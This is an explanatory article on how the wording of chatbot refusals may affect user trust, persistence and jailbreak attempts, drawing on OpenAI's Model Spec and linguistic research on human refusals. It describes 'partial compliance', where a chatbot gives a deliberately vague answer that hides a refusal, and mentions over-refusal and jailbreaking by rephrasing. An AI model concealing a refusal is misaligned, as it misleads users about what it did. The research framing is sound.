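# How the Wording of AI Refusals Affects User Persistence, Trust and Jailbreak Attempts

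## What is an AI refusal, and how can its wording vary?

An AI refusal is a response in which a chatbot does not provide what the user asked for. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Their developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, instructions that could get someone hurt, or private facts about another person. A refusal may be one short sentence or several paragraphs. Some refusals give a reason, and some offer other help. Researchers in linguistics, human-computer interaction and AI safety have begun to ask whether such differences in wording affect what users think of the chatbot and whether they then give up, ask again or try to trick it into answering.

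### Why chatbots refuse

Developers often write a policy on what their models should refuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its policy as the Model Spec. The company trains its models to follow the Spec and tests whether they do, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but it does not claim that they follow it perfectly. Training may lag behind revisions to the Spec or teach unintended habits, and it cannot cover every situation that comes up with users. A refusal may therefore reflect the policy or be a mistake, and the user cannot be sure which.

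In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructed its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". A model could give a public official's office number but not their personal one. OpenAI has since revised the Spec more than once. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of October 29, 2026, describes a version organized around five values, including harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with the previous one and found that its highest-authority rules put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information.

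Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits for its models and lets developers, the businesses that build products on them, direct those products within these limits. A shop's customer-service bot may refuse a request for free shipping because the shop told it to. If the bot says "I'm not allowed to do that," the user cannot tell whether the rule came from OpenAI or the shop.

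Some refusals come from outside the model, because many services run separate filters that screen requests and block those that look dangerous. OpenAI says it may block specific requests as a system-level precaution, which is outside the scope of the Model Spec. When a filter blocks a request, the user may see only an error message. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies refusals with concepts from linguistics, calls such a block "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", since the model wrote none of it.

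### One request, six wordings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the home address of a former landlord, giving the landlord's name and the city but no reason for asking. The chatbot does not supply the address, and it could word its response in at least six ways.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Capacity-based refusal | "I don't have access to address records, so I can't look that up." |
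| Policy-based refusal | "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses." |
| Ethics-based refusal | "I won't share that. Giving out someone's home address without their consent could expose them to harassment." |
| Redirection | "I can't give you a home address, but I can help you write to your former landlord through the managing agent." |
| Partial compliance | "People who want to reach a former landlord often start with the lease, which usually lists contact details, or with the company that managed the building." |

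A user who receives the bare refusal learns only that they won't get the address. The cause might be a rule, a technical gap or a misreading of the question. The capacity-based wording attributes the refusal to the system's limits. It implies no disapproval of the request, which a chatbot with better tools could presumably meet. Li and colleagues classify a refusal as capacity-based if it cites missing access, tools or knowledge, or the model's lack of a body or feelings.

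With the policy-based wording, what stands in the way is a rule of the system's own, such as a guideline or a safety policy. The chatbot presents itself as bound by a decision that someone else made. In the ethics-based wording the obstacle lies in the requested act, because the act is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Li and colleagues separate the two by asking where the responsibility for the refusal lands. A model that cites a rule treats the boundary as imposed from outside, whereas a model that gives a moral reason implicitly adopts the judgement as its own and moves the blame toward the person who asked. The ethics-based example is also the only one of the six in which the landlord appears as somebody with an interest in the matter. (Linguists call a speaker's explanation for not doing what was expected an account, and they study how accounts protect each party's face, the social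 self-image that a person claims.)

In a redirection, the chatbot openly declines and suggests another route. In the example, it doesn't explain why it won't give the address, but tells the user that they can send a letter through the agent. In partial compliance, the chatbot hides the refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, an experiment on how people judge chatbot answers, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) define partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never states a refusal. The user may well conclude that the chatbot misunderstood the question or doesn't know the answer. Li and colleagues use the term differently, for a response that gives a recognizable part of what the user wanted, such as the street without the house number.

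The six types of refusal differ in two ways. Bare, capacity-based, policy-based and ethics-based refusals differ in the reason the chatbot gives, if any, while redirection and partial compliance are distinguished by the help it provides. Any reason can be combined with either kind of help, so a policy-based refusal can end with an offer to write to the managing agent. Researchers also categorize refusals differently. Zheng and colleagues put all refusals that come with an explanation in one category, so comparing that category with bare refusals cannot separate the effect of citing a rule from the effect of naming a harm.

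### The decision, the wording and the purpose of a rule

The decision to refuse is separate from the choice of wording. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. Both sample answers decline, but OpenAI marks the one that stops at "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation and approves the one that goes on to offer help with appeals and patient advocates. For a request about multiplying a dangerous pathogen, however, OpenAI approves that bare wording because it considers a hard refusal appropriate for malicious intent.

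A response can also be worded as a refusal but still comply. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to build a bomb asks for a calculation of its volume, and a faulty answer opens with a statement that the model cannot help with bombs, followed by the calculation. Li and colleagues likewise classify a response by whether the model carried out the request, even if the response states otherwise. Experiments on wording therefore have to keep the decision to comply or refuse the same for all users. If one group gets the landlord's address and the other gets a moral reason for withholding it, a difference in their satisfaction could come entirely from the address.

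Citing a rule also differs from stating what the rule protects. A chatbot that says "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses" tells the user that a rule exists. If it says "People have a right not to have strangers turn up at their door", it gives a purpose the rule might serve, without mentioning guidelines. It can also do both in one sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real responses often mix ethical language, policy-like phrasing and offers of other help, which makes some of their labels ambiguous.

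Ethics-based refusals all give a moral reason, but only some also pass judgement on the user. A chatbot can explain that published addresses expose people to harassment, or it can rebuke the user by saying that trying to find out where somebody lives is inappropriate. If users respond badly to ethics-based refusals, the rebuke could be the cause, and calmly explaining the harm might work better.

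### Clarification, persistence and jailbreak attempts

Suppose the user receives the policy-based refusal and replies that the landlord never returned a deposit, that a small-claims case is about to begin, and that a business address would be enough for serving the papers. This reply is a clarification, because the user truthfully adds facts missing from the first message. Here it also changes what the request is for. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wanted its models to list self-employed real estate agents with their contact details, and treated refusing to do so on privacy grounds as an error. A model following the Spec could therefore be allowed to give the landlord's business address but not the home address.

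A chatbot can even prompt the clarification itself. When a user in one of OpenAI's examples asks for a mayor's personal phone number, the approved answer declines and invites the user to explain the purpose of the contact, so that the model can help through official channels. (OpenAI elsewhere forbids the model to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the mayor's case the decision has already fallen, and the question serves only to find another route.)

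Persistence is any further attempt to get what the chatbot refused. The tenant is persisting if they explain the deposit and still ask for the home address, send the same question again, or argue that the address is in a public register anyway. Asking only for a business address instead doesn't count. Much persistence is harmless, and some of it corrects a real mistake by the chatbot.

A jailbreak attempt is a deliberate attempt to make a system produce what its developers built it to refuse. It is a kind of persistence when it follows a refusal, but a user can also open a conversation with one. It differs from other kinds of persistence in the user's intention, which is seldom visible in the text. For example, a tenant who mentions real court papers is clarifying, while someone who wants to harass the landlord and mentions court papers to sound respectable is attempting a jailbreak, even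 though both may type the same sentence.

A user can reword a refused request and get an answer without doing anything wrong. OpenAI accepts that a model will sometimes provide in one framing what it refuses in another. It says a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. It calls this "not ideal" and regards the thief's use of the list as human misuse. A shopkeeper might simply have asked a clumsy question first and then a clearer one.

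### Measuring what a refusal does

Satisfaction is a user's judgement of a single answer, and researchers measure it by asking users. Zheng and colleagues had participants rate each answer immediately after reading it, on seven-point scales including satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot in future.

Trust means willingness to rely on the system, and users can still trust a system that gives them an unsatisfying answer. The tenant may be annoyed about the address and still rely on what the chatbot says about how deposits work. Researchers can ask users about trust in a questionnaire, or observe whether they follow the chatbot's next piece of advice or check it elsewhere. Users' ratings of their willingness to return are an approximate measure, because people also return to tools they distrust when they have nothing better.

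To observe persistence, a researcher needs to see what the user does after the refusal. Logs of real conversations contain these follow-up messages, and a laboratory study can collect them if participants are free to keep typing. Zheng and colleagues could not observe persistence because their participants saw a prepared request and answer, then filled in a survey. Some studies may instead ask people what they would do next, but stated intentions may be a poor guide to behaviour.

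Jailbreak attempts are the hardest of these outcomes to measure because they depend on the user's intention, which has to be inferred. Human coders or a classifying program can judge each follow-up message, but they will inevitably mistake some harmless users for malicious ones and vice versa. Experimenters can avoid this guesswork by assigning the intention. Zheng and colleagues paired the same neutral request, such as one for classic jokes, with either a harmless purpose (a light-hearted book) or a malicious one (material to offend people with). However, participants who are playing a role have little reason to work hard for the answer.

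### The central question

It is plausible that citing an external rule, instead of saying what is wrong with the request, leads users to look for a workaround. A user told only of a guideline may see it as an obstacle to getting the address and look for a phrasing it does not cover. Nothing in the refusal prompts them to consider the landlord's safety. The opposite effect is about as plausible. Citing a rule avoids accusing the user, and people live with many rules they never test, whereas a tenant given a moral reason may well reply that the chatbot has misjudged them. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated reason may affect whether users revise their behaviour, distrust the model or simply rephrase the request, but they analysed what models write and did not test the suggestion on users.

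The answer matters for safety because models follow their policies imperfectly. Each further attempt gives the system another chance to fail, so wording that provokes more attempts increases the risk even when the decision to refuse is correct. Wording also matters to legitimate users. A refusal that doesn't hint at a lawful route may leave the tenant's claim unsent, and a provider that treats every follow-up request as an attack may come to suspect the tenant. That could have consequences beyond the conversation, since OpenAI lists monitoring for unusual activity among its possible precautions, and misuse of its models can lead to action against a user's account.

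## How do linguists classify refusals?

Linguists were studying how people refuse one another decades before modern chatbots existed. Most of this research belongs to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do by speaking, such as promising, apologizing or turning someone down. Its categories help describe more exactly how "I can't share that" differs from "I won't" and "I'm not allowed to". But linguists devised these categories for people, who have reputations and relationships to protect, and some don't apply well to machines.

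### Strategies and adjuncts

Many later studies, including Li and colleagues' work on chatbots, build on a classification that Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published in 1990. They asked 60 people to write refusals for 12 situations: 20 Japanese speakers writing in Japanese, 20 Japanese speakers writing in English, and 20 Americans. According to *I refuse you!*, a later article on refusals, the three researchers coded the answers using 33 categories.

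The University of Minnesota's Center for Advanced Research on Language Acquisition (CARLA) reproduces the classification on its teaching page *Refusals*. A refusal is direct if the speaker says "no", "I refuse", "I can't" or "I won't". In an indirect refusal, the listener has to infer the "no". The speaker may give an excuse ("I have a headache"), propose an alternative ("Why don't you ask someone else?") or state a principle ("I never do business with friends"). Criticizing the request or the person who made it ("Who do you think you are?") counts as an attempt to dissuade. The speaker may also avoid answering by joking, changing the subject or saying nothing.

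People also surround a refusal with adjuncts, such as thanks, sympathy, "uhm" or "I'd love to". Takahashi and Beebe (1987) explain in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English* that an adjunct would not be a refusal on its own. Someone who says only "I'd love to" has accepted. Coders record each refusal as a sequence of these parts. If a guest declines dinner by apologizing, mentioning theatre tickets and suggesting a drink afterwards, the code is regret, excuse, alternative.

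In this system, "excuse" covers any reason for refusing, and it is by far the most common strategy. Takahashi and Beebe counted an average of 9.5 excuses, 4.1 direct expressions and 0.3 statements of principle or philosophy per American across 12 situations. Japanese participants writing in Japanese averaged 9.9 excuses and 0.9 statements of principle or philosophy.

The classification has no separate category for refusals that cite a rule. The nearest is the statement of principle, and Takahashi and Beebe give two examples of it from their Japanese groups. One speaker makes it a rule to eat moderately, and another cites an office regulation about where employees should handle business matters. The first speaker made the rule and could drop it, while the office worker has to obey the regulation. A chatbot that cites its guidelines resembles the office worker, but the classification does not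 separate the two cases.

### Collecting refusals

Both studies used a discourse completion test, a questionnaire that describes a situation and leaves a blank for what the participant would say. Takahashi and Beebe designed each blank so that only a refusal would fit, but kept the word "refusal" out of the instructions to avoid influencing the answers. Their situations covered requests, invitations, offers and suggestions from people of higher, equal and lower status. A researcher can collect hundreds of comparable refusals this way in an afternoon, but participants write what they think they would say, which may differ from what they would say in a real conversation.

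*Eliciting Refusals* (Morrison and Holmes, 2003) compared how the same six women refused in three settings, to find out how far refusals given in tests differ from what people say in conversation. Anthea Morrison invited each of the women, all friends of hers, for a recorded chat. She offered food and drink until the friend declined, and asked whether the friend would like to run a half-marathon with her. All six turned down the run. At least a week later they acted out similar scenes with her, and a week after that they filled in a written test.

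The friends took an average of 2.7 turns and 5.2 strategies to turn down the half-marathon in the real conversation, and the results were similar in the acted scenes. In writing, they used one turn and an average of 2.5 strategies. Written refusals of food and drink also averaged 2.5 strategies, but in conversation a single strategy such as "no thanks" was enough. Morrison and Holmes suggest that participants may just have been filling the space on the page.

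Six friends are a very small sample, but a larger comparison of methods points to a similar conclusion. In Turnbull's *An appraisal of pragmatic elicitation techniques* (2001), a researcher telephoned students who had volunteered for a project and asked them to come in at seven on a Saturday morning. Written and oral discourse completion both produced refusals unlike the natural ones. People took more care when refusing someone of high status in role play and in an experiment with real calls, but discourse completion did not show this effect.

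Collecting refusals in writing instead of speech is less of a weakness than usual in research on chatbots, because chatbot users mostly type. The missing turns are a bigger problem, because persistence happens in the turns that the questionnaire leaves out.

### Face and the weight of a refusal

The most influential explanation of why refusals need softening comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which takes the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act unimpeded. A refusal threatens both. When the chatbot refuses to give the tenant the landlord's address, it threatens the tenant's positive face by not going along with the request, and the tenant's negative face by forcing a plan to be changed or given up.

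Brown and Levinson proposed that three quantities add up to the weight of such a threat:

W(x) = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R(x)

Here S is the speaker, H the hearer and x the act, such as refusing a loan. D is the social distance between them, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act. Suppose each term runs from 1 to 5. Refusing a large loan to a close friend might score 1 + 1 + 5, and refusing a small favour to an unfamiliar manager might score 3 + 3 + 1. Both total 7, so the theory predicts about the same amount of politeness.

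A speaker should choose a more cautious strategy as the weight increases. *Social interaction and face*, an eLanguages teaching page, illustrates the options with someone at a bus stop who has no money for the fare. The person can demand money outright, ask in a friendly way, apologize for the trouble and ask formally, remark on having forgotten to go to the bank, or walk home without asking. A friend who doesn't want to lend the money has matching choices: a flat "no", a warm "you know I would if I could", a formal "I'm terribly sorry, but I can't", a remark about being short of cash too, or lending the money to avoid refusing.

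Researchers have challenged the theory. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews objections by linguists who work on Japanese and Chinese. They argue that politeness in these languages often means acknowledging each person's place in a group, regardless of the speaker's goals. The distance term is also doubtful. The linguist Nessa Wolfson observed that people are least polite to intimates and near-strangers and most polite to those they know moderately well, and a simple sum cannot reproduce this pattern.

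When the speaker is a chatbot, the imposition, R, keeps its meaning better than the other terms in the formula. Being refused the address may delay the tenant's court claim whether a person or a chatbot refuses. Power is harder to assign. The tenant can give the chatbot instructions and close the window at any time, but cannot make it answer, and the company behind it can suspend the tenant's account. Distance has no obvious value either, since one user may be typing to the chatbot for the first time and another may confide in it every evening. A researcher using the formula would have to ask users how close they feel to the chatbot and how powerful they think it is.

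The speaker's own face is the part of the theory that applies least well to chatbots. Li and colleagues note that people who apologize or explain themselves protect the hearer but lose some of their own standing. A chatbot has no evident standing to lose, although its developer has a reputation, so users may give its apologies less weight. The user's face is still at stake, since a tenant, for example, can feel accused by a sentence without believing that anyone meant it.

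The formula also has no term for the reason the speaker gives. It predicts how much softening a refusal needs, but not whether citing a rule, a lack of means or a moral objection would work best.

### Why people delay, soften and explain

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, explain softening differently. They call acceptance the "preferred" response to a request or invitation and refusal the "dispreferred" one. These terms describe the form of the response, not what anyone privately wants. A preferred response can be quick and plain, whereas a dispreferred one usually comes late, with padding and a reason. According to CARLA, the delay suggests that the speaker has good grounds for refusing and would have accepted if possible.

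In CARLA's example, a boss asks an employee to work two extra hours that evening. The employee begins with "Uh, I'd really like to", follows it with "but I can't", and then adds an apology, a mention of other plans and a second "can't". The opening words warn the boss that a refusal is coming and express goodwill.

Even silence can be taken as a refusal. Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig (2010), in *I'm Sorry-Can I Think About It?*, point out that people interpret almost any reply in terms of what came before it, so a vague answer or a question can count as a refusal. They also report that native English speakers most often reject advice from their academic advisers by giving reasons or suggesting alternatives.

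The half-marathon conversations show why inability is such a popular reason for refusing. One friend, whom Morrison and Holmes call Brenda, first said that she shouldn't be running at all because of her feet. When Morrison pressed her, she said "I don't like jogging", but immediately took it back ("I don't mind it") and said that she wasn't fit enough and had the wrong body type. She had briefly admitted that she didn't want to run, then replaced that reason with two things she could not help. Another friend said she would be so far behind that she would embarrass Morrison.

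A speaker who refuses by citing unwillingness tells the other person that their wish was not worth the effort, whereas citing inability leaves open that it was. The sociologist John Heritage described explanations as showing that the speaker is not at fault, which protects both people and their relationship.

Some refusals don't need this treatment. The same friends turned down food and drink with just "no" or "no thanks", probably because an offer is meant to benefit the person who declines it. A request to a chatbot is meant to benefit the person who asks, so by human standards a refusal should include some softening and a reason, and "I can't help with that" has neither. A chatbot also can't easily soften a refusal by hesitating, because users would attribute the pause to slow software.

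### Excuses, justifications and causes

The reasons people give for refusing can be excuses or justifications. The sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman drew this distinction between explanations for awkward conduct in their article *Accounts* (1968). (Their "excuse" is narrower than the one in the classification of refusals.) A person who gives an excuse concedes that the conduct was unfortunate but denies full responsibility for it, for example by saying that the car broke down. A person who gives a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the conduct was wrong, as a doctor might after refusing to tell a curious neighbour a patient's diagnosis.

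"I don't have access to address records" is an excuse in this sense, and "Giving out someone's home address could expose them to harassment" is a justification. "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses" works as an excuse if the chatbot presents the rule as a constraint it must follow, but is closer to a justification if the chatbot presents the rule as a good one. Citing a rule or a moral reason shifts blame away from the chatbot, whereas pleading inability, as Li and colleagues note, leaves the blame with the speaker.

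The psychologist Bernard Weiner sorted the causes people name by whether they lie inside or outside the speaker, whether they are stable or temporary, and whether the speaker can control them. A broken leg, for example, is internal, temporary and uncontrollable. Weiner and his colleagues reported in 1987 that people tend to accept uncontrollable reasons, whether internal, like a broken leg, or external, like a broken car. Internal, controllable reasons, such as "I didn't want to go", tend to make the other person angry. Asking again later makes more sense when the reason is temporary.

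### What Chinese students say when they refuse

Fang and Zhao (2026) used two of these dimensions to examine refusals in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*. They gave a written discourse completion test to 100 university students in Hebei, aged 18 to 21. Each student refused eight requests in Chinese. The requests came from a teacher and a counsellor whom the student knew well, a distant boss (twice), a friend, a classmate, a stranger and an unfamiliar neighbour. Nobody told the students to give reasons, but they gave 777 explanations. The two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 86 per cent of their codes, then coded the rest together.

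| Kind of cause | Example | Share of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the speaker, uncontrollable | Illness, social anxiety | 35.9% |
| Outside the speaker, uncontrollable | A sick mother who needs care | 27.8% |
| Inside the speaker, controllable | "I want to use it myself" | 19.0% |
| Vague | "I'm busy" | 17.2% |
| Outside the speaker, controllable | A timetable the speaker could change | None |

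Nearly two thirds of the explanations named something the student could not help. Fang and Zhao think the last category stayed empty because admitting to being able to remove the obstacle amounts to saying "I could help, but I won't". Students could also present the same obstacle in different ways. One refused to lend lecture notes because she needed them for revision, which was her own choice. Another said hers were incomplete, and a third blamed the teacher for not covering anything worth writing down.

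Fang and Zhao compared the reasons given by the 63 students who had explained every refusal, and found that the kind of reason varied with the relationship. The students cited outside causes beyond their control 67 times to strangers and neighbours and 60 times to bosses, but only 26 times to friends and classmates and twice to teachers they knew well. They cited personal limitations more often to people they were close to, and gave vague reasons mostly to teachers and bosses. They openly put their own wishes first 42 times with strangers and neighbours, but only seven times with bosses.

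The relationship may not explain all of these differences, because the requests differed too. Students had to refuse a boss's request that they take a six-month business trip and a neighbour's request for an electric bicycle, and "it's broken" is a natural answer only to the second. The study shows which reasons students consider acceptable, but not how anyone reacted to them, because the answers were written and the requests imaginary.

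Few explanations cited a rule. Only 25 of the 777 appealed to a right, for example by citing a labour law that forbids overtime on rest days. That law protects the person refusing, while a chatbot's privacy guideline protects someone else.

When a chatbot refuses because of a guideline, the cause can also look different from each side of the conversation. For the chatbot, the rule is external and uncontrollable, the kind of reason that people usually accept. But the company that wrote the rule could change it. In Weiner's original scheme, as Fang and Zhao explain, an external cause is controllable if another person is responsible for it and could have acted differently, and such causes tend to provoke anger or blame. Users may therefore accept the reason if they think only of the chatbot, but resent it if they think of the company.

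### The landlord refusals, coded

We can code the six answers to the tenant by strategy, by their effect on the tenant's face and by where they place the cause. Other coders might code some of them differently.

| Refusal | Strategy | Threat to the tenant's face | Location of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare: "I can't help with that." | Direct | Blocks the plan, with no reassurance | Not stated |
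| Capacity-based: "I don't have access to address records, so I can't look that up." | Excuse, then direct | Blocks the plan without disapproval | Inside the chatbot, beyond its control |
| Policy-based: "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses." | Excuse or statement of principle | Blocks the plan and hints that the request is of a forbidden kind | Outside the chatbot, in a rule that someone else could change |
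| Ethics-based: "I won't share that", followed by the risk of harassment | Direct, then a reason | Blocks the plan and implies disapproval | In the requested act, with the decision presented as the chatbot's own |
| Redirection: "I can't give you a home address, but I can help you write to your former landlord through the managing agent." | Direct, then an alternative | Blocks one plan and steers the tenant toward another | Not stated |
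| Partial compliance: general advice about leases and managing companies | Avoidance | Slight, unless the tenant notices | Hidden |

Classifying refusals by strategy alone would not be enough to study the effect of citing a rule. A refusal that cites a missing database and one that cites a privacy guideline can both count as excuses, and they differ clearly only in the cause they give. Li and colleagues therefore record the stated reason for a refusal separately from its wording.

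The redirection is less gentle than it looks, since suggestions and offers also threaten negative face. The tenant asked for an address and is now being nudged toward writing a letter. A usable alternative is usually worth that small imposition, but the suggestion may annoy someone who has already written three letters to the agent.

### "Can't", "won't" and "not allowed to"

Takahashi and Beebe put "I can't" and "I won't" in the same category of direct refusals, although the first expresses inability and the second unwillingness.

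"Can't" is the most ambiguous of the three. It may mean that the speaker lacks the means ("I can't lift that") or that a rule forbids the act ("I can't discuss my patients"). It may also be a polite way of saying that the speaker would rather not. People rarely mind the ambiguity because the rest of the conversation usually makes the meaning clear. The employee who can't stay late, for example, goes on to mention other plans. A chatbot's bare refusal lacks that context, so it could have any of the three meanings.

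"Can't" may also sound blunt with little else around it. In Takahashi and Beebe's study, Japanese undergraduates in New York had the weakest English of the groups and used direct expressions most often, 6.0 times each across the 12 situations, compared with 4.1 for the Americans. They used "I can't" especially often. One student answered a boss's invitation with "I'm very very sorry, I can't go." The more fluent Japanese speakers varied the phrase ("I don't think I can", "I won't be able to") and said more before or after it.

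"Won't" presents the refusal as a decision, so it is the clearest of the three about who is refusing. It is also the riskiest between people, because a refusal tends to anger the hearer when its cause is internal to the speaker and within the speaker's control. A speaker who says "I won't" usually has to justify the decision, which may be why the phrase goes naturally with a moral reason.

"Not allowed to" implies that a third party forbids the action but doesn't identify them, which is why a customer refused free shipping by a shop's bot could not tell whose rule it was. The phrase also implies no objection to the request itself. A shop assistant who isn't allowed to give refunds without a receipt may well think the customer deserves one, and the customer may take the phrase as an invitation to look for a way around the rule together. "I won't", followed by the risk to the landlord, makes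 it much harder to see the chatbot as an ally, but it also gives the tenant a judgement to dispute, which a plain statement of a rule would not.

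## When one person refuses another, which refusals bring a second request?

Since at least the 1980s, psychologists and communication researchers have studied how people react to refusals, mostly of small favours. Their work supports two opposing views of refusals that blame something outside the speaker. Such an excuse may end the matter, because the speaker seems blameless and unable to change anything. It may also prompt a second request, because the asker learns what to get around. For example, someone who asks to borrow a friend's car on Friday and hears "I need it for work that day" can ask about Saturday. If the friend says only "no", the asker may ask why, drop the matter or lose their temper.

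### Obstacles and the second request

The obstacle account starts with the first request. Francik and Clark (1985), in *How to Make Requests That Overcome Obstacles to Compliance*, proposed that speakers design a request around the greatest obstacle they foresee to getting what they want. Someone who doubts that a passer-by has a watch might ask, "Do you have the time?" If the passer-by has a watch but is hurrying, the speaker might instead ask, "Sorry to stop you, what time is it?"

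At that stage the asker is guessing at the obstacle. If the refusal gives a reason, a second request can address it. Danette Ifert and Michael Roloff's *Overcoming expressed obstacles to compliance* (1997) compared three classes of obstacle: unwillingness, inability and imposition. In a refusal based on imposition, the speaker says that complying would demand too much of them or upset their plans. The friend with the car could give any of these three reasons, or none.

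| Obstacle | Refusal | Possible second request |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | "I don't want to lend it." | "What if I fill the tank?" |
| Inability | "It's at the garage." | "When do you get it back?" |
| Imposition | "I need it for work that day." | "Could I have it in the evening?" |
| None stated | "No." | "Why not?" |

A refusal that cites a rule is hard to place in this scheme. A friend who says "My insurance doesn't cover other drivers" may be happy to lend the car. The refusal resembles inability, but the friend could still lend the car, unlike someone whose car is being repaired.

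The wording of the first request also affects the refusal. Paulson and Roloff (1997), in *The Effect of Request Form and Content on Constructing Obstacles to Compliance*, found that people consider a request more polite and more conventional if it mentions a possible obstacle, especially unwillingness ("Would you be willing to...?"). Such requests also tend to receive more polite refusals. So if people in everyday conversation push less after a polite refusal, the reason could be that they were polite people to begin with.

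### Unwillingness, inability and face

*Responding to refusals of requests* examined four reactions to a refusal: the desire to persist, attempts at persuasion, inquiries (such as "Is it the insurance?") and forgiving statements (such as "Don't worry, I'll take the bus"). Only the forgiving statement releases the other person from the request. Men and women persisted in similar ways.

Ifert and Roloff looked at how sensitive requesters are to what others express and how well they can adjust the impression they make. Requesters with more of both skills were more likely to attempt further persuasion after a refusal that cited unwillingness than after one that cited inability or imposition. They were also less likely to do facework, the small repairs that protect both people's face.

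These requesters may see unwillingness as the obstacle they are best equipped to change. Someone who notices a friend's hesitation and knows how to respond to it might persuade the friend to lend a car, but that skill wouldn't help if the car had a broken gearbox. The finding concerns requesters with particular skills, so it doesn't establish that people in general push harder against unwillingness.

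The obstacle account also has a gap, in that it is better at predicting what a second request will contain than whether anyone will make one. Imposition seems the easiest of the three obstacles to address, because the asker can choose another day, yet these skilled requesters used less persuasion when the obstacle was imposition than when it was unwillingness.

Threats to face may partly explain why some refusals bring a second request. The more a refusal threatens requesters' positive and negative face, the more they want to persist and the more persuasion they use. A requester who feels slighted has another reason to continue, because a "yes" would undo some of the slight as well as provide the favour. Requesters' forgiving statements do not appear to depend on any particular threat.

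People's judgements of refusals fit this pattern in one respect, since they consider a refusal less effective the more it threatens the requester's negative face. But they consider it more effective the more it threatens the refuser's own positive face. A neighbour who declines to look after a cat by saying "I'm hopeless with animals, I'd forget to feed it" looks slightly foolish, and the cat's owner will probably not insist. The admission may be convincing because it embarrasses the neighbour.

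Whether people consider a refusal appropriate depends on several kinds of threat. When one kind is low, they tend to find it inappropriate to increase another, so adding self-criticism to a refusal won't necessarily make it more acceptable. These are judgements of messages, and someone who rates a refusal as effective might still argue with it if they needed the favour.

### Refusals without a reason

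Persuasion researchers call a refusal without an explanation a rebuff, which corresponds to a bare refusal in chatbot research. People usually start with friendly or at least acceptable ways of getting what they want, and turn to harsher ones after a rebuff. Cruz (2015), in *Anger, Goals, and Compliance-Gaining*, describes this as one of the most consistent findings in research on how people get others to comply. Researchers have found it among parents whose children misbehave, managers at work and people recruiting campaign volunteers. Hample and Dallinger named the pattern in 1997 because it occurred so consistently, specifically after unexplained refusals.

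Many researchers attribute the change to anger. A rebuff interrupts what the asker is trying to do, which makes them angry, and harsher tactics then seem more acceptable to them. Others attribute it to a shift in the asker's priorities. Someone who asks a favour also wants to seem reasonable and stay on good terms, which restrains them at first. After a rebuff, they may care relatively more about getting the favour, so they allow themselves messages they would have rejected before.

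Mikolic, Parker and Pruitt (1997) measured anger at a time when most researchers assumed it was present without measuring it. They had a confederate, someone secretly working with them, refuse participants' requests. Participants moved steadily to harsher tactics, and the escalation was related to how angry they were. The team found this again in two further experiments, in which participants also reported growing anger and frustration as the refusals continued.

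Cruz had participants interact with a confederate who either cooperated with instructions or did not, and measured the participants' anger, their goals and how positive or negative their messages were. Anger explained the harsher messages well, but changes in goals did not.

Blame may determine how angry people become. In Cruz's model, the asker first blames the other person for the failure and then becomes angry. Earlier research that Cruz reviewed suggests that people blame others more for conduct that seems controllable, intentional, unfair or unexpected. Expectations also affect tactics. In interviews designed to elicit persuasive messages, people tried more strategies on someone who had seemed well disposed but refused anyway. They also used more punishments against such a person after their first attempt.

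An explanation could therefore calm the asker by moving the blame away from the person refusing. "It's at the garage" gives a reason the friend can't help, whereas a plain "no" leaves the asker to guess at the reason, perhaps unkindly. But Cruz only compared a confederate who cooperated with one who didn't. The experiment included no refusal with a good excuse, so it doesn't show how much calmer an excuse would have kept people.

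Research on rebuffs is also better at showing how people persist than how many do. Cruz's model applies only while the asker still wants compliance and considers the matter important, and it leaves out people who give up. If a bare "no" made most people walk away and the rest furious, a study of only those who persisted would find the anger but not that most people had left.

### Asking "Why not?"

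An asker who wants to continue can do more with a reason than with a flat refusal. Franklin Boster and colleagues built a technique on this idea in 2009 and called it "dump-and-chase", a term from ice hockey. The asker responds to a reason for refusing by arguing that it isn't a real problem. If the other person gives no reason, the asker says "Why not?" and then addresses the answer.

PsyBlog's *Don't Take No For An Answer* gives the results of their two experiments. In the first, researchers asked 60 passers-by to watch a bicycle for ten minutes. With dump-and-chase, 60 per cent agreed. Another group heard the request with an empty justification, which amounted to "because I can't watch it", and 45 per cent of them agreed. In a third group, the researchers first asked for twenty minutes and then came down to ten, and only 20 per cent agreed. (People in this group may have suspected that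 someone who wanted twenty minutes would not be back in ten.)

The 60 per cent includes the roughly 40 per cent of the dump-and-chase group who agreed straight away, so arguing won over about a third of those who had refused. That is four people if the researchers divided the 60 passers-by evenly among the groups. Dump-and-chase did significantly better than the reduced request, but not significantly better than the empty justification.

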